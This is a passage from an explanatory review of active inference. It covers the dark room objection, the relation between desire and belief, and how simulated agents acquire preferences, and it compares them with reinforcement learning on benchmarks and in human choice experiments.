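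*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived the objection. Sun and Firestone argue that hunger need not drive an agent out of a dark room, citing the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that hunger there is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Giving the agent a fixed prediction that it drinks when thirsty does not help, because people who are fasting, or who learn that the water is unsafe, do not drink. The prediction must therefore be open to revision, but then a thirsty agent could drop it instead of looking for water. Sun and Firestone concede that Friston's own suggestion, that we predict we will not stay in dark rooms, does get the agent out, but object that a suitable self-prediction could explain any behaviour.

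Van de Cruys and colleagues answered that agents need predictions biased towards good outcomes, such as adequate blood sugar during a famine. Each prediction has a precision, meaning how confidently the agent holds it against contrary evidence. The agent acts to fulfil a precise prediction but revises an imprecise one. Some bodily predictions are highly precise from birth, but in a hunger striker a political expectation temporarily outweighs them. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) appealed to curiosity instead. An agent that minimizes surprise over a long period has to learn about its world, so it leaves the room and accepts more prediction error for a while.

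Sun and Firestone reject both answers in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip, a thermostat and everything else the body needs, and they doubt that anyone would stay there either. Adding friends and hikes to the optimistic predictions would not solve the problem, because which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation where others hope for a feast. The optimistic bias therefore assumes the desires that predictions were meant to replace. Curiosity does not explain every case either, because people reread poems they know well, and a terminally ill patient may take a trip that will never improve later predictions. Klein (2020) sides with Sun and Firestone in *Predictive Processing*, and adds that a system that tests and corrects its guesses may be too slow when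 a lion approaches.

The appeal to curiosity has another weakness. Seth and three colleagues write that terms favouring exploration arise naturally from the mathematics. But three of the four had argued that same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that extending free energy into the future gives an agent no reason to explore.

The discrete-time version of active inference avoids the dark room more simply, because neither pragmatic nor epistemic value rewards predictability as such. An agent without preferences scores a familiar dark room the same as any other familiar place, and scores a place where it can learn something higher. An agent that prefers food or company has a reason to leave even when it has nothing left to learn. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, argue that expected free energy solves the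 problem, because long periods in the dark do not match a human's preferences, although they might match a bat's. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and distinguished the drive for information from the drive for reward.

A reward learner would also stay in the dark if darkness brought the most reward, so the dark room gives no reason to prefer one account to the other.

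### Wanting without expecting, expecting without wanting

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (December 2024), Byrnes argued that the foundations of active inference are deeply incompatible with the common-sense fact that people can want things they do not expect and expect things they do not want. Sun and Firestone give the example of someone going out for the evening who predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this one would make the person drink more, and the friends who heard it would encourage the drinking to keep their own prediction errors low.

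Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state cannot represent both where a person's hand is and where they want it to be. For example, their arm may hang at their side while they want to be holding a mug. In some predictive processing models, the brain falsely predicts that the hand has already arrived and gives little weight to the senses until reflexes make the prediction true. But people can watch their hand as they reach and correct its path when something disturbs it, which is hard to explain if the brain is discounting what they see. Yon and colleagues also cite addiction, in which people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it.

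Discrete-time active inference can represent an agent that wants an outcome it does not expect, because it stores preferences and forecasts in separate distributions, which can give the same outcome different probabilities. For example, a dental patient might put the chance of pain at 0.9 without an injection and 0.2 with one, while her prior preference gives pain a probability of 0.05. The pragmatic value is −2.70 without the injection and −0.64 with it, so she asks for the injection. If the dentist has none left, she expects pain with probability 0.9, and her preference stays at 0.05.

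Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, use an even simpler agent, which prefers to see red but lives in entirely blue surroundings. With experience it learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. Champion and colleagues make the corresponding point about the mathematics. The generative model already implies a probability for every observation, and that probability is not the preference. They therefore place the preference outside the model, in a "target distribution", and blame some of the confusion on papers that write both quantities as P(o). Smith and colleagues argue that active inference models of motor control need no desires, while active inference models of decisions contain terms for what the agent desires and how strongly.

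Junker and colleagues think this reply changes the theory. In the version they call optimistic, the agent has only predictions, and the stubborn ones drive its actions. In the preference version, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and co-workers, the agent also has the distribution C. It ranks plans by C, and what it learns about the world does not change C, so C functions as a desire. They conclude that a theory cannot both posit only one kind of mental state and give a complete account of action.

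Parr, Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view in their 2022 textbook, which Junker and colleagues quote. They write that expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences, so preferring a course of action amounts to believing that one will take it. This fits the mathematics, in which the agent draws its actions from a probability distribution over policies, but that distribution depends on C. Two mammals with identical beliefs about burrows and weather will predict different actions for themselves if one prefers a body temperature of 37 °C and the other 20 °C, and no observation of burrows or weather would remove the difference.

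The claim that a single construct serves as both belief and desire is false for the version of active inference that most researchers use. The weaker claim that goals and beliefs have the same mathematical form, and that the agent combines them in one calculation, still holds. The same claim can be made for reinforcement learning if rewards are converted into preferences.

The claim that a goal can be a prediction would be stronger if agents revised their preferences by the same rule as their beliefs. Junker and colleagues doubt that this can work, because an agent that learns what it likes by counting what it observes will end up liking whatever it expects. Their example is a diner who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, infers a love of spaghetti from this, and eats it for life. If the diner instead learns from how the food tastes, the preference comes from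 something other than the counting rule. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) still defends reducing desire to belief and calls the dichotomy between them unnecessary. Krupnik defines desire as an inference from the agent's general emotional state to the precision of its plans. A hard case for this definition is a patient whose dentist has run out of painkilling injections, because she still wants relief although no plan offers any.

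### Wishful thinking

Where a theorist puts the preference also affects how accurately the agent sees the world. In a 2019 paper that Champion and colleagues quote, Parr and Friston compared the active inference agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm preferred outcomes, and they equated the preference with the model's probability for observations. Champion and colleagues show that if the preference is inside the model, and changes neither the probability of each observation given a state nor the inference from observations back to states, then the agent's initial belief about states must equal its preference over states.

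A mammal that prefers a warm burrow with probability 0.9 would then have to start 0.9 sure that the burrow is warm. Suppose it feels a cold draught, which has a probability of 0.2 in a warm burrow and 0.8 in a cold one. Its confidence that the burrow is warm drops only to 0.69, whereas an animal that started at 0.5 would drop to 0.2. Champion and colleagues add that newer presentations of the theory no longer make the assumption that causes this.

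Theorists can keep preferences from distorting an agent's beliefs by using them only to rank its plans, as van Oostrum and colleagues do. A cold animal modeled this way may still try a burrow that is probably cold if it has nowhere better to go, but its preference for warmth will not make it believe that the burrow is warm.

Other theorists think the bias is desirable. The optimistic version needs an agent that keeps expecting a friendly environment even in a cold or barren one, which the philosopher Wanja Wiese describes as "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". Van de Cruys and colleagues defend optimism with William James's argument that the evidence for a belief often becomes available only to someone who has already adopted it. They add that clinical depression seems to go with both greater realism and less motivation. They also cite placebo studies in which a confident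 expectation of relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters manipulate patients' confidence.

The placebo studies are the best of this evidence, because the experimenters changed the expectation and the response changed with it. They show that expecting relief can bring some relief, but not that wanting relief is the same as expecting it, since a patient who thinks the pill is useless may want relief just as much. The link with depression is weaker evidence still, because low motivation could have causes other than realism. Optimism also helps only when the good outcome is within reach. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation by Friston and co-workers in which the agent first saw the correct sequence of movements and only then gained the power to act, so what it had learned to expect was attainable. Van de Cruys and colleagues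 accept this limit, writing that agents that expect too much are soon disappointed and lose confidence in their later expectations.

The dental patient shows how the bias can do harm. If she replaced her forecast with her preference, she would put the chance of pain at 0.05 with or without the injection, and she would have no reason to ask for it. A defender of optimistic predictions would say that her body predicts freedom from pain with enough precision to make her act, while she also forecasts, less precisely, that the drilling will hurt. This accounts for her behaviour, but it gives her one state that moves her and resists evidence, and another that follows the evidence and does not move her, which is Hume's distinction in new terms. Yon and colleagues explain why one state cannot serve as both a desire and a belief. Giving a prediction more weight means giving less to the evidence that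 could correct it, so a prediction strong enough to make her act as a desire does would respond too little to evidence to be a belief.

An agent can also adopt the bias temporarily. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention planning as inference, in which the agent assumes that it has reached the desired outcome and infers which actions would have led there. The mammal that gives a burrow a 0.8 chance of being warm supposes that it went in and ended up warm, and under that supposition the burrow is certainly warm. This does no harm while the animal compares plans, but an animal that kept the supposition as a forecast would enter with no idea where to go if the burrow was cold.

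## Simulated agents that learn their preferences

Most current models keep an agent's preferences separate from its forecasts, so in a simulation the preferences have to come from somewhere else, usually the designer. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that active inference agents in general cannot learn what they should do, and that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of preferences affects an agent. Instead of writing preferences, a designer can copy them from a reward signal, let the agent learn them from experience, or extract them from recordings of an expert.

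### Preferences written by the designer

The easiest method is to score every possible observation and turn the scores into probabilities. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) sorts sensor readings from a mechanical system into levels and gives each level a log-probability one unit above the level below it. With four levels, the preferences would be 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, so the agent tries to deform the system as much as possible. For a second system, the paper favours low vibration, which gives the same kind of agent the opposite goal.

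*JAXbounce* (2026), a Pong-like benchmark for active inference, uses a preference about a single number, a collision signal. The preference is a bell curve centred on the target value of 1, and its width determines the penalty for a step without a collision (a signal of 0). The penalty is 0.5 when the curve's variance is 1, and 5 when it is 0.1.

Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of writing preferences for one task. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner, without knowing at first where its moves lead. Six of its 256 possible four-move plans reach the goal. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft preference spreads it and gives more to tiles nearer the goal. Either kind can stay fixed for the whole episode, or the designer can shape it by writing a separate preference for each step to lay out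 a route.

Ten agents of each type ran for 200 episodes. With hard, shaped preferences, all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and still failed now and then. Without shaping, success rates rose, collapsed at around episode 50, and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft preferences did slightly better.

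The unshaped agents struggled partly because they gave overly favourable scores to plans they had hardly tried. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. An agent that knows it will be on a wrong tile has a KL divergence of 4.61 for that step. An agent with no idea where it will be predicts all nine tiles equally and has a divergence of only 1.91, because a flat distribution is closer to the preference than one with its peak in the wrong place. Even on the best route, the agent is on wrong tiles for three steps before it reaches the goal. The table adds up the risk over four steps, and lower scores are better.

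| Plan | One fixed goal | A separate goal for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Known route to the goal | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Plan the agent has never tried | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Known plan that misses every target | 18.4 | 18.4 |

With one fixed goal, the untried plan scores better than the route that works. Two other parts of the scheme reduce this problem. First, the agent also scores each plan by its variational free energy, which is high, and counts against the plan, when the agent is unsure where the plan leads. Second, the agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same move and picks the move with the highest total, so the six good plans can together outweigh a bad plan even when the bad plan is the most probable one. Trying unfamiliar plans also helps the agent learn where they lead.

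Shaping helped the agents succeed but also made them learn less. The shaped agents found one route and stuck to it, while the unshaped agents eventually discovered all six, which might help them if something blocked a path. Preferences had a similar side effect in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a study of simulated agents that have to manage bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Changing the agents' preferences changed the model they learned, even though the learning rule doesn't include preferences, because agents with different preferences went to different places and so had different experiences to learn from.

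Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Soft preferences correspond to frequent rewards, and hard preferences to rewards that come only at the goal. Shaping a preference corresponds to the old practice of adding intermediate rewards.

### Preferences copied from a reward signal

In larger simulations, researchers often skip this design work by treating the environment's reward as another of the agent's observations and making the agent prefer high rewards. Sajid and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared active inference with reinforcement learning on FrozenLake, a standard test environment.

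In their version, a frozen lake has nine tiles. A Frisbee is on one of two known tiles, and a hole is on the other. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100, falling into the hole scores 0, and an episode lasts at most 15 moves. The active inference agent observes its position and a score that can be positive, negative or neutral. Its log preference is 4 for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, so it prefers the Frisbee to the hole by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000.

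Sajid and colleagues compared it with two kinds of reward learner. Q-learning keeps a value estimate for every action in every state and corrects it with reward prediction errors. One version made a random move 10% of the time, and in another the share of random moves started at 100% and fell to zero. The second kind, Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning, keeps probability distributions over what each move does and where the reward is. It samples 50 possible lakes from those distributions, solves each one and averages the resulting values. They also ran an active inference agent without preferences. The table gives average scores over 200 runs of 500 episodes.

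| Agent | Lake stays the same | Frisbee and hole swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, fewer random moves over time | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

Active inference and the Bayesian reward learner performed equally well when the lake did not change. In the second condition, the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times, and active inference performed much better. After the first swap, the reward learners needed about 40 episodes to recover, while the active inference agent needed one.

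This large gap arose because the researchers had built both possible arrangements of the lake into the active inference agent's model. When the Frisbee was not where it expected, the agent only had to infer that the other arrangement now held. The reward learners had to unlearn what they knew, which became harder for the Bayesian one as it gathered more evidence for the old arrangement. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reward learner with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might do as well. So the result shows how useful it is to know in advance that the world has two states, but it is little evidence about whether goals should be rewards or preferences.

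They then varied the rewards and converted each set into matching preferences. Whenever the Frisbee brought a reward, active inference and the Bayesian learner both scored between 99.4 and 99.9 and took about three moves. When only the hole carried a penalty, all three types of agent stayed away from both tiles until time ran out. These results are expected from the proofs about converting rewards into preferences.

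With no rewards and flat preferences, the Q-learner went in circles for 15 moves and scored 0, while the active inference agent scored 44.0. Sajid and colleagues argue that a scheme built to maximize reward can't produce meaningful behaviour in this situation, but their own Bayesian reward learner scored 39.9. The agents that scored higher in this experiment were the ones that track their uncertainty, and some reinforcement learning agents do. A score near 50 also takes no skill here. The agent ends up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee, because finding either one shows where the other is, and once it knows the lake, it has no reason to go anywhere in particular.

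When the researchers instead let an agent without preferences learn what it would observe on each tile, it explored in a more orderly way. It covered the unvisited tiles without returning to old ones, which random moves would rarely achieve.

In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025), the agent also has to learn its model of the world, starting without one. It learns from a small arcade game in which a paddle returns a ball towards rows of targets. The agent receives a reward for hitting a central target, and a punishment for missing the ball or for letting a falling bomb land on the paddle when the ball isn't there to shield it. It receives 111 signals: 108 pixels, the position of the paddle, a reward signal and a punishment signal.

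Learning goes through three phases. First the paddle moves at random for 10,000 frames, and the agent groups signals that carry information about each other. Next it collects stretches of random play that include a reward. It deletes every transition into a punished state and keeps only states that can lead to a reward, or follow from one, within 32 steps. Eventually the kept states link up, so the agent can get from one reward to the next. In the last phase the agent chooses its own moves, always taking the shortest path to a rewarded state, and continues to learn from the results.

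The game's rules allow 258,552 transitions between states, and Friston and colleagues estimate that expert play needs about 1,000 of them. They compare the method to learning to ride a bike without learning all the ways to fall over.

This agent learns far more than the one on the frozen lake, but it does not learn what to want. A state becomes a goal because the reward signal was on when the agent was there. Friston and colleagues do treat punishment differently from ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward learner that counts a bomb as −1 will accept one to reach two more targets. Their agent has removed the transitions that lead to bombs from its model, so no number of targets can make up for a bomb.

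### Preferences learned from the agent's own experience

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn preferences without reward, by the kind of counting the mammal used to learn how often its burrow is warm. Each possible outcome starts with a count of 1. The agent raises an outcome's count whenever it meets that outcome, and its preference for the outcome is the count divided by the total.

A simplified version with two outcomes shows the consequences. At the start, the hole and the Frisbee each have a count of 1 and a preference of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent. If it falls into the hole by chance, the counts become 2 and 1, and the preferences 0.67 and 0.33. In the next episode, a plan that is certain to end in the hole has a pragmatic value of ln 0.67 = −0.41, compared with ln 0.33 = −1.10 for a plan that is certain to end at the Frisbee. The agent now picks the hole 67% of the time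 with a precision of 1, and 94% of the time with a precision of 4. A second fall raises these figures to 75% and 99%.

With a precision of 1, the agent behaves like Pólya's urn, in which a player draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of each colour eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Ten such agents in identical lakes would therefore end up with ten different preferences. With a precision above 1, one outcome eventually takes over completely, and chance events early on largely determine which.

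In some runs, the simulated agents met the hole first. The hole traps an agent, so one fall makes it observe the same outcome again and again, and these agents came to prefer holes. Agents that kept finding the Frisbee came to prefer Frisbees. When Sajid and colleagues let an agent learn about the lake and its own preferences at the same time, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

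A Q-learner that falls into the hole learns to avoid it, the opposite of what the counting agent learns. If the hole brings a reward of −100 and the learning rate is 0.5, as in these experiments, the first fall takes its estimate for that move from 0 to −50, and the second takes it to −75. Because reward has a sign and a size, an experience can make the Q-learner less likely to repeat it, whereas the counting rule adds to the count of every experience, whatever it was like. A reward learner that keeps exploring also arrives at roughly the same values whichever outcome it met first, because the reward signal keeps correcting its estimates. The counting agent has no comparable correction, since it is learning about its own habits.

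Junker and colleagues raised this objection with their diner who eats spaghetti for life, and the hole-seeking agents are a simulated example of it. Sajid and colleagues accept the result. They write that an agent in active inference succeeds if it settles into and maintains a consistent way of behaving, even if an observer would call that behaviour a failure. They add that developing "ulterior motives" is clearly undesirable in agents when someone wants a particular task done.

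For an animal, the definition seems too broad. Suppose a mammal starts with counts of 9 for warmth and 1 for cold, then spends ten nights in the cold. Its preference for warmth falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and it has little reason to look for a burrow. If it starts with counts of 900 and 100, the same ten nights lower the preference only to 0.89. The second mammal survives because it was born with strong preferences that experience can hardly change. Counting might still explain how an animal acquires less important preferences, such as one for a familiar path, but it can't be the source of the preferences that keep the animal alive.

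### Preferences learned from experts

The agent avoids the trouble with holes if it learns its preferences by counting the experiences of someone who doesn't fall into them. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained agents this way on three standard control tasks: getting a car out of a valley (MountainCar), keeping a pole upright on a cart (CartPole), and swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot).

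A preference written by hand can fail in MountainCar because the car has to back away from the goal before it can reach it. The natural choice, a bell curve centred on the goal, penalizes backing away, and several earlier studies had used something similar. Shin and colleagues instead learned a preference that changes with the situation. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs to predict what an expert would observe next from any given position. If experts on the valley floor backed up next with a probability of, say, 0.9, then backing up there has a pragmatic value of ln 0.9 = −0.11, while heading for the goal has a value of ln 0.1 = −2.30.

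The researchers added an epistemic term to this log preference and used the sum as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the environment's own reward only to measure performance. Over 50 runs, the learned preferences beat the hand-written ones on MountainCar and CartPole, and on MountainCar the agents with hand-written preferences hardly learned. (The paper's text and table number the experimental settings differently, and this account follows the text.) They left out the comparison for Acrobot, which has no obvious hand-written preference.

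They also tested two established ways of learning from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and the classic version they tested did worse than the learned preferences on MountainCar and CartPole. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation, did about as well as the learned preferences on MountainCar and Acrobot, and better on CartPole. The epistemic term made no significant difference overall, and on CartPole the agents without it learned faster at first. Shin and colleagues suspect that the term is unreliable until the agent has a decent model of the task. They note that they tested only fairly simple environments and that learning was unstable.

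The expert runs came from a public collection of agents that other programmers had trained by reinforcement learning, using the same reward that Shin and colleagues withheld from their own agents. The preferences their agents learned therefore still came indirectly from that reward. The method also treats everything an expert often observes as something the expert wants. For example, an agent that learned from a driver who passes the same traffic jam every morning would come to prefer the jam.

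### Agents with no preferences at all

Some researchers have tried to model agents without preferences. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle tries to keep as many different courses of action open as it can, for as long as it can. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares such agents with active inference agents on a 5×5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each move uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and an agent that runs out of energy can never move again. Food comes and goes at random at each source, and an agent can see whether a source has food only by standing on it.

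The agent without preferences still feeds itself, because dying would leave it with only one option. An agent that can always choose freely among five moves gains ln 5 = 1.61 per step on the measure it maximizes. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future is worth about 16, compared with 0 for a dead agent. The agent wandered over the whole grid when its energy was above 15 and headed for food when its energy was lower.

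The active inference agent was given a low preference for having no energy and valued all other states equally. When it always chose the plan with the best score, it settled at one food source and stayed in the area. This is partly because of the ambiguity term, which penalizes noisy signals. Away from the corners, the agent's two food signals are pure noise, which adds a penalty of 2 × ln 2 = 1.39 to its score at every step. On a food source, one of the signals becomes exact and the penalty drops to 0.69. The agent is therefore drawn to places where its signals are less noisy, even though it was given no preference for them.

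Lower precision made the active inference agents range more widely but die sooner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote measured how widely each agent spread its time over the grid. As precision rose from 0.5 to 10, this measure fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over 15 tiles to an even spread over two. At a precision of 0.8, the two types of agent lived about equally long and chose their moves about equally randomly, but the agent without preferences travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. No precision made the active inference agents match the agents without preferences on both lifespan and range.

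The agent without preferences has a less visible goal, because the designers decided that an agent without energy loses all its options. If it could keep moving while starving, it would have no reason to eat. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite an argument by Alex Kiefer that the two theories differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit. They also expect active inference agents to explore more in richer worlds, since almost everything worth finding out in the simulated world was in two corners. Their result shows that simple rules without preferences can produce lively, self-preserving behaviour, but not that active inference agents are generally timid.

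### Performance on standard benchmarks

Environments of nine or 25 tiles are very small by machine learning standards, and active inference has been slow to compete on harder tasks. In an early test on the video game Doom, active inference agents did better than reward-maximizing agents, but Sajid and colleagues point out that those opponents were active inference agents without the epistemic term, not standard reinforcement learners. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that so far the approach "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". They try to change this by building active inference into an existing type of reinforcement learning.

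Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of an agent's total future reward, while ordinary methods estimate only the average. Akgül and colleagues added an encoder, a network that compresses each situation and action into a probabilistic summary, so that the agent can treat similar situations alike. Unlike most earlier active inference agents, theirs does not need to learn an explicit model of how the world changes.

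They tested it on 19 tasks in which an agent controls a simulated body, such as a soft robot or a running dog. In five of these, the agent had to work from raw images. They compared it with four other methods: DSAC, a leading distributional method; DRND, which is built for exploration; DrQ-v2, which is designed for control from images; and DTD3, their own agent without the active inference component. The table gives each method's average rank by final reward, where 1 is the best possible.

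| Tasks | Distributional Active Inference | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | not run |
| Simulated bodies (7) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | not run |
| Simulated bodies, from images (5) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The new agent had the best average rank in all three groups and learned faster by the researchers' measure. It took about 12% more computing time than DTD3, but less than DSAC or DRND. Average ranks don't show how large the wins were, but Akgül and colleagues say their agent was clearly better on some of the hardest tasks and about level with the best rival on the others. They ran each task ten times, or five times for the image tasks, and included no rival that plans with a learned model of the world.

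A smaller experiment suggests that the new agent's advantage comes from compressing the world well. The agent moved around a grid with two visible coordinates, and only one combination of the two affected what happened. As the distance to the best state grew, a model-based learner and a standard distributional learner both stopped reaching it, while the new agent still did. On a grid that could not be simplified this way, the new agent did no better than the standard distributional learner.

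The goals of Akgül and colleagues' agent are an ordinary reward function. They turn the total reward into a preference by the usual exponential rule, and the environment supplies the reward at every step. They acknowledge that the agent doesn't compute an explicit expected free energy and has no separate epistemic value. It explores through its uncertainty about future rewards and by adding random noise to its actions, which worked better in their tests than rewarding varied behaviour.

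## Choice experiments with people

People come to an experiment with preferences, but researchers see only the choices people make. Researchers test whether active inference describes people better than reward learning does by fitting models from both theories to the same choices and comparing the fits.

### Scoring a model against a person's choices

A model of choice gives every option a probability on each trial. Its free parameters, such as a learning rate or a precision, can differ from person to person. The researcher searches for the parameter values that make one person's choices most probable. The probability that the fitted model gives to the whole series of choices is its likelihood, L.

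A model with more parameters nearly always reaches a higher likelihood, because it can adapt to accidents in the data. Two common scores therefore add a penalty for each parameter, and lower scores are better:

Bayesian information criterion (BIC) = k ln n − 2 ln L

Akaike information criterion (AIC) = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of trials. Suppose someone makes 120 choices between two options, and we use three models to predict them.

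| Model | Free parameters | Probability given to each actual choice | −2 ln L | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0.50 | 166.4 | 166.4 | 166.4 |
| Simple | 2 | 0.60 | 122.6 | 132.2 | 126.6 |
| Complex | 5 | 0.62 | 114.7 | 138.7 | 124.7 |

BIC favours the simple model and AIC the complex one, because with 120 trials BIC charges 4.8 points per parameter and AIC only 2.

Researchers also estimate how common each model is within a group of people. A model's exceedance probability is the probability that it is more common than every rival, and a "protected" version accounts for the possibility that apparent differences in how common the models are arose by chance. A high value means the model is probably the most common, but it doesn't measure how much better the model fits. Careful researchers also run a recovery test, simulating choices from each model and checking that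 the scoring method identifies the model that produced them.

All these scores rank only the models that the researcher chose to include, so a model can win easily because its rivals lack something that people have.

### A taste for varied snacks

KL divergence implies that an agent matching its outcomes to a preference distribution should like varied outcomes. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, with 20 students in Salzburg who had not eaten for at least 3.5 hours. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters used the six ranked in the middle, so that nobody played for a snack they loved or hated.

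On each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries. A lottery contained one to four different snacks, each with an equal chance of coming up. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and played out the lottery the student had chosen. In half of the trials the two lotteries had nearly the same expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

When two snack lotteries have the same expected utility, expected utility theory predicts that people will choose each about half the time, whereas KL control predicts that they will favor the one with more possible snacks. For someone who likes four snacks equally, an even lottery over all four has the same expected utility as getting one of them for certain, but its entropy is 1.39 nats instead of 0. With a precision of 1, a KL-control agent picks the four-snack lottery 80% of the time.

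Schwartenbeck and colleagues first tested which features of the lotteries predicted each student's choices. Expected utility did, as both theories predict. Entropy also predicted choices for most students, with 14 reliably favouring higher-entropy lotteries, three reliably avoiding them, and three showing no reliable tendency. The researchers also controlled for risk, measured as the variance of the utilities, so a simple liking for gambles doesn't explain the result.

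They then fitted KL control and expected utility as full models of choice. On their scale, scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Precision fitted to each person | Precision fixed at 4 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| KL control | −4,680 | −5,171 |
| Expected utility | −4,957 | −5,167 |

When precision was fitted, KL control led expected utility by 276 points and fitted 15 of the 20 students better, though one student accounts for 182 of those points. The lead disappeared when precision was fixed. In KL control, precision multiplies the whole score, including the entropy, so fitting it lets the model give different people stronger or weaker tastes for variety. The model cannot represent a dislike of variety, because precision is never negative. The three students who avoided variety were among the five whom expected utility fitted better.

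The researchers also picked out the trials where KL control gave one lottery at least a 70% chance of being chosen and expected utility gave it 55% or less. On 75% of these trials, students chose the lottery that KL control favoured. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers had already fitted the models to the same choices.

A second experiment had no payoffs. Nineteen people chose between options containing one to four colours, then saw a square in one of the chosen option's colours for four seconds. The experimenters again used only colours that people neither liked nor disliked much. People tended to choose the option with more colours.

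Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe this tendency as keeping one's options open. But a random draw decided which snack each student got, so the variety was of no practical use to them. People may enjoy a fuller screen, which would explain both experiments. The researchers accept that a utility model could include a bonus for novelty, but argue that their theory is better because it requires the taste for variety, whereas a utility model has to add it by hand. If the theory does require that taste, the three students who avoided variety are evidence against it.

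### Paying for information

Active inference also predicts that people will seek information. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* by asking 25 people to collect apples, which the experimenters later exchanged for money. On each of 120 trials, participants chose between two paths. The safe path always gave six apples. The risky path gave 0 to 12, averaging 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from trial to trial. On some trials, participants could first pay a ranger one apple to learn the context.

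Someone who cares only about apples should pay the ranger once they know the payoffs, so paying is not in itself a sign of curiosity. Both paths average six apples when the context is unknown. Knowing the context lets them take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which averages 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger.

Participants nearly always asked when they could. They almost always took the risky path in the good context and mostly took the safe path in the bad one. The active inference model failed to predict that they would still occasionally take the risky path in the bad context late in the experiment. When they didn't know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. That fits poorly with the snack study, since people who like varied outcomes should prefer a path that pays anything from 0 to 12 over one that always pays 6. A dislike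 of financial risk may have cancelled out the taste for variety.

Zhang and colleagues fitted three models. The active inference model had five free parameters, including separate weights for learning the path's payoffs, for learning the current context and for gaining apples. A model-free reinforcement learner had two parameters and only updated its estimate of each option's payoff. A model-based learner had three parameters, learned the payoffs by the same rule as the active inference model, and took into account that it could choose its path after hearing from the ranger.

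Active inference had the best BIC, despite the penalty for its extra parameters. The scores appear in a chart, not as numbers in the text. The recovery test worked well, so the three models can be told apart in this task.

Neither reinforcement learner had an information bonus. The model-based learner's initial payoff estimates are the same for both contexts, so finding out which context it is in has no estimated benefit that would justify giving up an apple. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of lacking an information bonus by switching off the information terms in a simulated active inference agent. The agent rarely asked the ranger at first and took much longer to find the best strategy, whereas the human participants asked from the beginning.

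This shows that a model with an early drive for information describes people better than models without one. The drive need not be curiosity. The instructions told participants that the two contexts paid differently, and a reward maximizer that used this hint would expect the ranger's information to have some value before seeing any payoffs. The reinforcement learning models had no way to use the hint.

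### What the EEG recordings add

Zhang and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated which regions the signals came from. They then looked for regions whose activity rose and fell with quantities in the fitted active inference model. Expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, while participants decided whether to ask the ranger, and with activity in the nearby middle frontal gyrus while they chose a path.

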